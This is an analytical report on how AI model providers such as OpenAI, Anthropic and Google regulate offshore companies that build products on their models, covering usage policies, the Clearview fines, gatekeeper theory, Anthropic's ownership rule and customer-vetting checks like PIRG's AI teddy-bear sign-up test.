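# AI model providers as regulators of the offshore companies that build on them

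## Why regulation reaches some AI deployers and not others

Many companies that sell AI products use models owned by other companies. A handful of upstream providers ("providers"), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run large models on their own servers and sell access to them. Their business customers, called deployers, use that access to build products such as tutoring apps, customer-service bots and talking toys, which they offer to the public under their own names.

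A deployer can set up almost anywhere. If it is based in one country and its users are in another, the authorities where the users live may have trouble enforcing their rules against it. The provider can act at once. It has a contract with the deployer, a published usage policy that lists forbidden and restricted uses, some view of the traffic, and the power to cut off the deployer's access to its models. OpenAI used that power in November 2025 against FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells AI teddy bears. The provider therefore looks rather like a regulator, though how far the likeness goes depends partly on why public regulation misses some deployers.

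### One request, from phone to model and back

When a sixteen-year-old in Athens types a message into a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, the app sends it to the deployer's server. The server adds text she never sees, including instructions that set the character's name and manner, the earlier conversation, and perhaps some notes on her tastes. It sends all of this through the provider's API (application programming interface, the connection through which one company's software calls another's), along with a key that identifies the deployer's account. The provider's machines check the key, run the model on the text, often run automatic filters over it, and return an answer. The provider bills the deployer. The deployer's server can still edit or block the answer before it appears on the phone.

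Sometimes a deployer buys access to a model through a cloud firm or another reseller. The provider may then know who the reseller is but not who the deployer is.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The app's name and its answers; often not which model writes them | Whether to go on using the app |
| Deployer | The user's account, payments and stated age; its own instructions and advertising | The character, the audience, the price, the choice of model |
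| Provider | The account that pays, and the text that passes through the API; seldom who the user is | The model's training, the filters, and whether the deployer gets any answers |

Neither the model provider nor the deployer sees the whole product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the result as "distributed responsibility". The paper covers only companies that fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or modify it in some other way. Such a company knows only part of how the original developer built the model, and can damage its safeguards without noticing. Research cited in the paper found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can do this. The original developer, meanwhile, cannot foresee every modification. A deployer that only adds instructions is less likely to damage the safeguards, but knowledge is still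 divided, because the provider has the text of the conversations while the deployer has sign-up details such as the user's age.

The number of deployers also matters. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year, according to Williams and colleagues. There are few large providers, but an authority that wants to deal with deployers one by one would face roughly 18,000 for this service alone, based on figures that are three years old.

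The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The maker of the companion app, which this report calls a deployer, is therefore a provider under the Act. OpenAI is also a provider, of a "general-purpose AI model". A deployer under the Act is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than private purposes. A school that buys the app for its counsellors would be a deployer, while the girl in Athens is neither a deployer nor a provider.

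### Three ways to be out of reach

A deployer is offshore to a country if it is based elsewhere and has few or no staff or assets in that country, whether or not its base is a tax haven. A New York company with no European office is offshore to a Greek regulator. Google, Amazon and Meta are foreign to Greece too, but they have establishments in the EU. Experts told the Greek newsroom Solomon that this is why European privacy law has been effective against them (*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, 2025).

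Three different things can put a company beyond the law, and they are easily confused. Being offshore is not enough by itself.

The deployer's home country may have no rule. California has had a statute on companion chatbots since January 2026, but many countries have no similar law.

Some rules exist but don't apply abroad. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Shenzhen company that sells its chatbot only abroad falls outside them. The laws of the users' country may not reach the company either. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

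In other cases, the law of the users' country covers the foreign company and the authority issues a decision, but nothing happens because the authority cannot enforce it.

If no rule exists, a legislature in the deployer's country can pass one, and if a rule's scope is too narrow, legislators can broaden it. But better drafting doesn't help when nobody can enforce a decision. The EU is the clearest example, because its legislators have written laws that cover foreign companies about as broadly as anyone could ask.

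### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever it is based. The companion app's maker offers it to people in Greece, which is enough to bring the app under the Act.

The article also covers providers and deployers, as the Act defines those terms, in countries outside the Union if their system's output is used in the Union. Suppose a firm in Paris sends job applications to an overseas contractor, which runs them through a screening system there and emails back a ranking. The contractor has sold no AI system to anyone in Europe, but the Act applies to it because the Paris firm uses the ranking, which is the system's output. Without this clause, a European company could avoid the Act by sending the work abroad.

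The clause's scope is slightly unclear because the Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union. A company that did not foresee its output being used there could argue that the Act does not cover it. The companion app's operator could not make that argument, because its subscribers include Greek teenagers.

### What became of the Clearview fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a similar reach and a longer record. It covers companies outside the Union that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Clearview AI, an American company that has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces, has been a hard test of the law. Clearview runs its own recognition system and rents no language model, so it isn't a deployer in the sense used here. But like an offshore deployer, it has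 no office, assets or representative in Europe.

Greece fined Clearview AI €20 million in July 2022. France and Italy also fined it, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Solomon put the penalties at roughly €100 million and found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid none of them. It had still not paid by October 2025, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, whose criminal complaint against the company is covered in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

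Solomon's account of the Greek fine against Clearview shows why such a penalty is hard to collect. The authority first had to notify the company, which it tried to do through the foreign ministry and the Greek consulate in New York, but no one from Clearview came to receive the document. The revenue authority, which would normally collect the fine, found no economic activity in Greece or the EU to collect from. American courts offered no alternative. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, had already warned that many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative fines as binding, and Greece has no treaty with the United States that changes this. The GDPR requires companies like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, and the AI Act places a similar requirement on foreign providers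 of high-risk systems. Clearview never appointed one, but this further breach can only lead to another fine. The original fine was meant to name and shame, and a Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment."

Britain's case has gone differently because Clearview has contested it, disputing that UK law covers the company. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the Information Commissioner imposed a penalty of more than £7.5 million in May 2022, a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Even if the Commissioner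 wins on jurisdiction, the Commissioner will still have to collect the penalty from a company in New York.

Foreign companies that earn revenue in Europe have something to lose by defying the GDPR, so defiance by Clearview, which has American government contracts, does not prove that the law is ineffective abroad. But many offshore services are harder to reach than Clearview, which has a known address. Solomon's reporters believe that PimEyes, a face-search site open to the public, is registered in Belize, and they found smaller services that operate anonymously and take payment in cryptocurrency.

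The Dutch regulator tried a different approach. It warned organisations in the Netherlands, which have Dutch addresses and bank accounts, that they themselves could face heavy fines for using Clearview.

### Pressing on someone within reach

It is an old strategy to put pressure on a party within reach whose cooperation the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave this strategy its standard theory. Kraakman defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. A fraudulent share offering needs their signatures, so a law that punishes them for signing can stop the fraud even if the fraudster is never caught.

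Kraakman did not think that relying on gatekeepers is always worthwhile. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out his four conditions for doing so, and AI providers meet them unevenly.

First, there must be serious misconduct that workable penalties cannot deter. The Clearview record suggests this will often be true when the deployer is offshore and its product does real damage.

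Next, the gatekeeper's own incentives to prevent misconduct must be missing or too weak, since otherwise no law is needed. Providers have reasons to act without a law, mainly to avoid bad publicity, but they also have a financial reason not to. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A model provider does benefit slightly, because it bills the companion app at the same rate for harmful conversations as for harmless ones.

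The hardest condition to meet is that the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. A deployer that loses one provider can sign up with another. It can also download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run without the developer's continuing permission, and then no provider can act as gatekeeper. Zittrain describes the same problem in file-sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of similar software because the newest networks had no central service to shut down. A provider's refusal therefore hurts a deployer roughly to the extent that the next-best model is worse or more expensive.

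Finally, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A model provider already has the text on its machines, which helps, though text without context can mislead. The rules can also backfire. In 1991 one court took the online service CompuServe for a passive conduit (wrongly, Zittrain says), and CompuServe escaped liability. In 1995 a New York court held another service, Prodigy, to a publisher's standard for a subscriber's allegedly defamatory post because Prodigy screened its message boards. The court conceded that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the decision a year later, but any rule that makes a provider liable for what it has looked at still risks discouraging it from looking.

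Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. Williams and colleagues worry that developers under a legal duty to prevent misuse would forbid all modifications or store everyone's chat logs for long periods. They still favour such duties, at least for the risks that modification creates, and want governments to monitor downstream companies before regulating them directly.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) raises a more general objection. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of the wrongdoing firm and its staff deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. The objection is strong when the company is domestic and a regulator can pursue it directly, but much weaker for an offshore deployer, because the direct enforcement it recommends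 failed in Athens and Rome.

How much a gatekeeper can do depends on how well it knows its client. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities; bouncers, who turn away customers that fail a simple test; and chaperones, who know a client's business well enough to steer it. An accountant can be a chaperone, but a model provider with thousands of customers who signed up online is mostly a bouncer.

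### The provider's place in the chain

Kraakman wrote about liability that the state imposes, but much of what providers do to their customers rests on the contracts between them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal 2017) offers a broader model that helps explain these actions. It treats regulation as a relationship among three parties: a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary that works between them. An auditor who inspects factories against a government's safety code, for example, is an intermediary.

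Regulators turn to intermediaries for what they lack, mainly access to the target, expertise, independence and legitimacy. A provider has excellent access and plenty of expertise, but its independence is doubtful because the deployer is its customer. The article warns about this arrangement because targets that pay the intermediary can shop around for a lenient one. It cites the 2012 fire at a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified.

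A provider's role in the model depends on the situation. If a government orders it to screen its customers, it is an intermediary. If it writes a usage policy without a government order and cuts off a deployer for breaking it, it is the regulator, since the model allows for private regulators. When the European Commission checks the provider's compliance with the AI Act, the provider is a target. It is therefore more useful to ask which regulatory tasks providers perform than whether they are regulators.

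### Five tasks

A regulator makes rules, decides which firms may enter the market, detects and punishes breaches, and hears complaints. A model provider has a counterpart to each of these functions.

- For making rules, it has the usage policy, which its contract makes binding on every customer.
- For admitting firms, it has the sign-up process and whatever know-your-customer checks it runs, meaning checks, first developed in banking, of who a customer is, who owns it and what it does.
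- For detecting breaches, it has the requests and answers that pass through its API, and software to search them.
- For punishing, it has warnings, limits on use, suspension, and termination, which is the permanent loss of access.
- For hearing complaints, it has reporting forms and appeal channels, although the girl in Athens would first have to find out whose model her companion runs on.

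## What providers' contracts forbid and whom they bind

A developer in Singapore who opens an account to build a companion app agrees to several documents at once. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, incorporate a usage policy, a policy on supported countries and regions, and extra terms for particular services, so a customer that violates any of them breaches the contract. OpenAI and Google arrange their documents differently, but they also make access conditional on following a usage policy.

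The rules in these documents forbid certain content, forbid or restrict certain uses, exclude certain customers, and exclude certain territories.

### Content and uses

The three providers agree most about content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all forbid child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without the subject's consent, help with self-harm, harassment and fraud. They differ over sexual content for adults. Anthropic forbids "erotic chats", and Google forbids content made for sexual gratification. OpenAI forbids sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything sexual that involves minors, but does not ban sexual content in general.

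A ban on a use can apply even when every sentence the model writes is harmless. A ranked list of job applicants contains nothing offensive, but it may keep someone from getting a job. Anthropic counts employment screening among eleven high-risk areas, which also include medical and legal advice, credit and housing. In these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it, and the individual concerned must be told that AI produced it. If the overseas contractor that ranks job applications for a Paris firm used Claude, Anthropic's model, it would owe these duties under its contract, whether or not a French authority could enforce the AI Act against it.

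OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in a similar list of areas without human review. It also forbids tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which govern developers who use Gemini models through Google's own API, forbid medical advice entirely.

As a result, one product can comply with one provider's rules and break another's.

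| Product | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic companion for adults | No general ban | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| App that diagnoses illness from symptoms | Needs appropriate involvement of a licensed professional | A qualified person must review each diagnosis first, and the patient must know that AI was used | Forbidden |
| Tool that writes honest leaflets for a candidate | Forbidden, as political campaigning | No ban unless it deceives | No ban unless it misleads |
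| Tutor for twelve-year-olds | No ban, but the content must suit their age | Needs extra safeguards | Forbidden |

Some of the rules resemble public law. OpenAI forbids facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and the lack of a legal basis for such a database was central to the European cases against Clearview. If Clearview had rented its recognition system from OpenAI, OpenAI could have switched the system off, a power the Greek authorities did not have.

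Anthropic also requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The disclosure need not name Claude or Anthropic, so the girl in Athens might not learn whose model her companion runs on.

### Customers and territories

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. An app that only uses a model to power its features doesn't need approval. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and forbids customers from giving access to anyone it has banned. All three providers also exclude customers that would use their models to build competing ones, a restriction that clearly serves the providers' commercial interests.

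OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to its rules, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers. A small developer that signs up online gets the standard terms.

Territorial rules apply both where an offshore deployer is located and where its users are. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, and may block an account that uses or offers access anywhere else. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits the same five, along with some countries that OpenAI supports, such as Libya, Myanmar and Nicaragua. Google requires developers to stay within its available regions when they use its API or offer an app built on it.

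These lists do little to restrict offshore deployers. Belize, the Bahamas, Seychelles and Greece appear on both OpenAI's list and Anthropic's, so a company in Belize can sell a companion app to Greek teenagers without violating either one.

### How the rules reach a deployer's users

The provider has no contract with most of the people who use its models. It can reach them through a flow-down clause, which obliges the deployer to impose the provider's rules on its own users. Under Google's general API terms, for example, the developer must "require your end users to comply" with the law and with Google's terms, and must not knowingly enable them to violate either. The deployer then writes matching rules into its own terms, which users accept when they install the app.

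Anthropic's commercial terms work mainly by making the deployer answer for its users. The customer "and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with Anthropic's policies, and the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. If a user breaks the rules, Anthropic may suspend the deployer. If a user uses the app to harass someone and the victim sues Anthropic, the deployer must pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct. An offshore deployer can agree to this without having the money to pay.

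Anthropic also addresses its Usage Policy directly to the end users of products built on Claude. But contracts normally bind only the people who agree to them, and a user who has never seen the policy probably has no agreement with Anthropic. In practice, the policy binds her through the deployer's terms, if at all.

A single AI feature can be subject to several companies' policies. Knack (2026), whose software lets businesses build their own applications, publishes a list of the outside policies that apply to its AI features. For its customer-support feature alone, the list includes policies from Intercom, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and a customer would have to read them all to know what she could ask the support bot.

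A flow-down clause gives the girl in Athens a list of things she must not do. Where a usage policy requires the deployer to protect her, the deployer has made that promise to the provider, not to her.

### Changing the rules alone

Anthropic may change its commercial terms at any time, and the changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if they respond to new law. Any other amendment needs both parties' signatures, so a deployer cannot change the terms alone and must either accept Anthropic's changes or stop using the service.

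Until October 2022, OpenAI reviewed applications built on its models, and developers had to wait for approval. That month it let them go ahead during the review, and on 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had moved from something like licensing to something more like policing. The 2026 rule on platforms that pass on access brings prior approval back for one class of customer.

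A change of wording can also bring a line of business under the rules or exempt it. In August 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only when the model's output went to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy, which the tracking service ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. A firm that sells candidate-screening software to employers, which was exempt in late 2025, now has to meet the requirements.

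Customers with negotiated contracts have some protection from policy changes. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements continue despite the new policy.

### Products for children

Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults but does not extend that limit to deployers. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* allows a deployer to let minors interact with Claude if the deployer adds further safeguards. Anthropic reasons that the deployer controls the product's design and audience, and so is best placed to deal with the risks. This argument has some merit, since a tutoring company may have a school's class list while Anthropic has only the text. But the policy also allows a child whom Anthropic would not accept as a user to reach the same model through a company that knows much less about the model than Anthropic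 does.

Anthropic's guidelines for organisations that serve minors suggest age verification, filtering, monitoring, and educational material on safe use. These organisations must also comply with child-privacy law and tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt (standing instructions for the model), though it warns that such measures can fail. It also promises periodic audits.

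It isn't clear how binding these guidelines are. The Usage Policy requires compliance with them, but they are mostly worded as "should" and presented as recommendations. If a deployer has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them. Suspension or termination may follow if the deployer refuses or the violations continue. A deployer that skips age checks could reasonably argue that it has broken no rule until Anthropic asks it to add them.

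Google, by contrast, bars developers from using the Gemini API in any service directed at or likely to be accessed by under-18s. The "likely to be accessed" condition matters more for companion apps, because a deployer cannot escape it by writing "adults only" in its terms if teenagers will plainly use the app anyway. Read literally, though, the rule covers most popular consumer apps, since seventeen-year-olds use those too, which leaves Google to choose whom to pursue. The rule does not extend to Google Cloud's services, which come under separate terms.

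OpenAI's policy mostly restricts what reaches children. A deployer may not expose minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, promote unhealthy dieting to them, shame their bodies, or encourage dangerous challenges. It also forbids sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. It does not exclude children's products as a class.

The three providers' terms treat an AI teddy bear differently. Under Google's terms for the Gemini API, the maker is in breach as soon as the bear goes on sale. A maker using Claude needs safeguards, and a maker using OpenAI's models is in breach only if the bear says something forbidden. Google's rule is the easiest to apply because a teddy bear is obviously for children, but Google first has to find out that the product is a teddy bear. The consumer group PIRG has tested what providers ask about this at sign-up.

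### Earlier surveys of the terms

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 model developers as of April 2024. Nineteen were based in the United States, and 12 of the 30 released their main models' weights openly. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it prohibited. He then checked every policy against the full list of 127 prohibited uses, recording a match only where the wording was nearly identical.

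The most common bans were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only 8 policies banned medical advice, and 7 each banned weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's policy had the most categories, at 69. OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and the startup Writer had 14.

These figures measure how much a policy states explicitly. Nine developers had no explicit ban on harm to children, but a general ban on illegal content would cover much of that harm, and Klyman's method would not count such a ban. A short policy can be as strict as a long one, though customers will have more trouble working out what it forbids.

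Klyman also found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. He thought strict enforcement could do harm by shutting out researchers and blocking beneficial uses. He noted that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them.

In a pilot study of early 2023, Lilian Edwards and colleagues examined the wider terms as private ordering, meaning rules that companies make by contract where legislators have not yet acted. They focused mainly on copyright and data protection, and found that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral platforms, much like search engines or social networks, even though the companies' own models generate the content. That is still partly true. Anthropic's current terms provide outputs "as is" and leave the customer to judge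 whether they suit its purpose. But Anthropic now also defends paying customers against claims that the outputs infringe intellectual property, which a neutral platform would have little reason to do.

Since those surveys, providers have added more rules about who the customer is and what its software can do. The sharpest change concerns who owns the customer. OpenAI has also added an approval rule for access platforms, and Anthropic now has requirements for machinery that a model controls, including that a human can stop it at any time.

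### The 50% rule

In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from China and other excluded places had kept using Anthropic's services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not sell, regardless of where the organisation operates. This includes entities more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such places.

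Anthropic's reasons concern national security and competition. It argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude to train rival models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Protecting users was not among the reasons. A Singapore tutoring company with a Chinese majority owner is barred and one with local owners passes the test, regardless of how careful either is with children.

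A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reported that Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Within hours of the news, the Chinese company Zhipu released a kit to help Claude's users switch to its cheaper model. The ban therefore did not meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must be able to stop the conduct whatever alternatives the market offers, at least for customers content with Zhipu's model.

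The rule can be hard to apply when ownership is indirect. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dubai holding company that owns 80% of a deployer in Singapore, it is hard to say how much of the deployer the Chinese company owns.

One method is to multiply the stakes. Sixty per cent of 80% is 48%, so the deployer falls just outside the 50% figure.

The other method is to trace majority ownership link by link, as the US Treasury does when it applies sanctions. The Chinese company owns most of the holding company, so the holding company's whole 80% stake counts as Chinese and the ban clearly covers the deployer.

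In a single chain of ownership, tracing catches every company that multiplying catches and some that it misses, because the product of the stakes can exceed 50% only if every stake does. When ownership runs through more than one route, multiplying can catch a company that tracing misses. If the Chinese company owned 30% of the deployer directly and 45% of a holding company that owned another 60% of the deployer, multiplying would give 30% plus 27%, or 57%. Tracing would count only the direct 30%, because the Chinese company has a minority stake in the holding company.

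The word "indirectly" in Anthropic's announcement means that ownership through chains of companies counts, but the announcement does not specify which method to use to calculate it. Anthropic's threshold is more than 50% ownership, whereas the US Treasury's threshold for sanctions is 50% *or more*, which also covers a 50-50 joint venture.

The gap probably makes no difference for the Singapore deployer. The 50% figure is only an example of a wider test, which is whether the ownership structure subjects the company to control from an excluded place. An owner with 60% of the holding company can normally choose its board, and that board can normally choose the deployer's, so the deployer is under Chinese control even if the Chinese company's economic share is 48%. The arithmetic would matter only if control were in real doubt, for instance because minority shareholders had a veto. If the holding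 company had its headquarters in Hong Kong, there would be no need to multiply the stakes, because a company in an excluded region would own 80% of the deployer directly.

### In court and out of it

Anthropic's commercial terms send most disputes to private arbitration, in Dublin under Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco under California law for everyone else. If the Singapore deployer ignored its contract and Anthropic won an award in San Francisco, that award would be easier to enforce abroad than the Greek fine against Clearview was. More than 170 countries, including Singapore, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions.

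But the award might not be worth the trouble. The same terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If the deployer had spent $20,000 on Claude in that time, Anthropic could recover at most $20,000, apart from the deployer's duty to cover claims by third parties. Either side may also ask for an injunction, but someone would then have to enforce it in Singapore.

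Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of the restrictions in AI developers' terms are legally weak. They say copyright largely doesn't protect model weights and outputs, so it is unclear what a developer is licensing when it attaches conditions to them. If the developer sues for breach of contract instead, American courts may hold that federal copyright law displaces the claim. Lemley and Henderson think bans on building competing models are legally weaker than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. They see some benefit in this weakness, because they would rather have legislatures than companies decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

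Their argument is weaker against a deployer that rents a model through an API. That deployer has agreed to conditions on a continuing service, and a company can set such conditions without owning a copyright in anything. The argument is stronger once outputs reach third parties. Anthropic's terms give the customer ownership of the outputs, and someone who later finds them on a website has made no promise to Anthropic.

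A provider rarely needs a court to enforce its rules. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it *reasonably believes* that the customer or one of its users is breaking them. It does not have to prove the breach first, and its terms exclude liability for losses that the suspension causes. Ending the contract takes longer, but by then a suspension may already have stopped the customer's app from working. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract, whether for convenience or for a serious breach that the customer could still fix, unless the law forbids it to provide the service.

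This leaves the deployer, rather than the provider, to start legal proceedings. Greece had to pursue Clearview for its fine, but a provider can just stop answering requests from the deployer's account. The deployer must then go to arbitration in San Francisco, and even if it wins, the contract excludes compensation for lost business, probably its largest loss. So a rule that would be hard to enforce in court can still be effective, as long as the deployer needs the provider's servers.

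A developer that releases an open-weight model cannot cut off a user's access, so it would have to sue to enforce its terms. Twelve of Klyman's 30 developers released their main models this way, with use restrictions in a licence or other terms. Lemley and Henderson's doubts matter most in these cases.

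## How providers check their customers, and proposals to require it

Google can enforce its ban on children's products only if it knows that a customer makes toys, and Anthropic can refuse Chinese-controlled companies only if it knows who owns them. Laws against money laundering have required banks to collect this kind of information for decades, and most proposals to make AI or cloud companies check their customers borrow from banking.

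### What a bank does

Suppose a Singapore company that sells talking toys opens an account at an American bank. The bank first identifies the customer by taking the company's legal name, address and registration number. It then verifies these details, usually against official documents or the Singapore company register.

Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. American rules require banks to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, and one individual who runs it. If the toymaker belonged to a Chinese company through the Dubai holding company described earlier, a woman in Shanghai who owned all of the Chinese company would have a 48% share of the toymaker. The bank would have to identify her, even if her name appeared on none of the toymaker's papers.

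The bank then rates the risk, which depends on the customer's country, its line of business and its plans for the account. A toymaker that expects $50,000 a month from European shops is an ordinary customer. The bank keeps watching the account, and if the toymaker receives $3 million from a mining company, the bank should ask why. If the bank suspects a crime, it must report its suspicion to the US Treasury, normally within 30 days, without telling the customer.

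AI providers take some of these steps, mostly because they choose to.

| Step | What AI providers do today |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Always, but ordinary sign-up can take little more than an email address and a payment card |
| Verify the identity | OpenAI and Anthropic do this for some products, features and programmes |
| Find the beneficial owner | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists this among its checks, though Anthropic's ownership rule depends on it |
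| Rate the risk | In part: Anthropic asks about intended use at sign-up, and OpenAI may screen a business for risk when it verifies one |
| Keep watching | Yes, mainly with software that searches requests and answers |
| Report suspicions | No general duty, though American online services must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse |

For a product like an AI toy, the risk rating matters more than the identity check. FoloToy sold its bears under its own name, so OpenAI would have learned nothing useful from checking the director's passport. OpenAI needed to know that the company was selling to children and whether anyone had tested what the bears would talk about.

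### Signing up to build a teddy bear

Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that had tested FoloToy's bear, wanted to see whether AI companies ask about such things. They signed up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic and recorded what each company asked. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich reported the results in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, which Park (2026), in *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, dates to 2 March 2026.

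Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of five AI model providers asked researchers "no substantive vetting questions". OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. The three were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News story.

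Anthropic's questions did not stop anyone from building the bear. That is consistent with its rules, which allow children's products that have extra safeguards. But NBC's reporters found that Anthropic never shows its supplementary guidelines on minors to developers who sign up as an "individual" instead of an "organization", even though a lone developer with an idea for a toy is probably the applicant who most needs to read them.

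Google did the worst job of enforcing its own rules, because it bans children's products but asked PIRG nothing that would have revealed one. PIRG also found five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's. These counts rely on advertising claims, some of which are doubtful. NBC News Clone notes that some toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems.

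OpenAI doesn't forbid children's products, so its failure to ask broke none of its own rules, but it left the company without a record of who was making them. Cross told Landymore that if she were an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. OpenAI replied to PIRG that its policies on minors bind every developer who uses the API, and that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as safe and harmful) to protect minors.

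As OpenAI's reply suggests, PIRG's test cannot show whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught a real toy after its launch, because PIRG built only a prototype that was never sold or used by children. A provider might reasonably let people experiment freely and start asking questions when their traffic grows. Building the prototype in fifteen minutes is also less alarming than it sounds, because a teddy bear of this sort is little more than a paragraph of instructions to the model, and developers pay partly to be able to build quickly.

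The sample also included only one sign-up at each company, which is too few to show how that company treats applicants in general, or whether a company in Belize would face more questions than a consumer group in the United States. The results describe sign-up in early 2026, and the companies can change the process at any time.

The test shows only that, on the day PIRG signed up as a new developer, four large AI companies did not ask who its product was for, so at that point they could not tell a toymaker from any other developer. Park, PIRG's president, argues from this that AI companies should not outsource child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

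### Who has to show a passport

OpenAI and Anthropic do have stricter checks than the ones PIRG met, but they apply them only to some customers.

OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" process in April 2025, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. To use the most advanced models, a developer had to show a government ID from a country where OpenAI supports its API. At that stage, OpenAI checked the identity of a person, who then vouched for the organisation.

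The process has since come closer to what banks do. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of November 2026, describes separate checks on businesses and individuals, and says that some products require both. For a business check, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name and address, official documents, and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. It may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the organisation. It may compare these details with official registers and run "compliance or risk screening". For an identity check, the applicant photographs an original document and may have to take a selfie.

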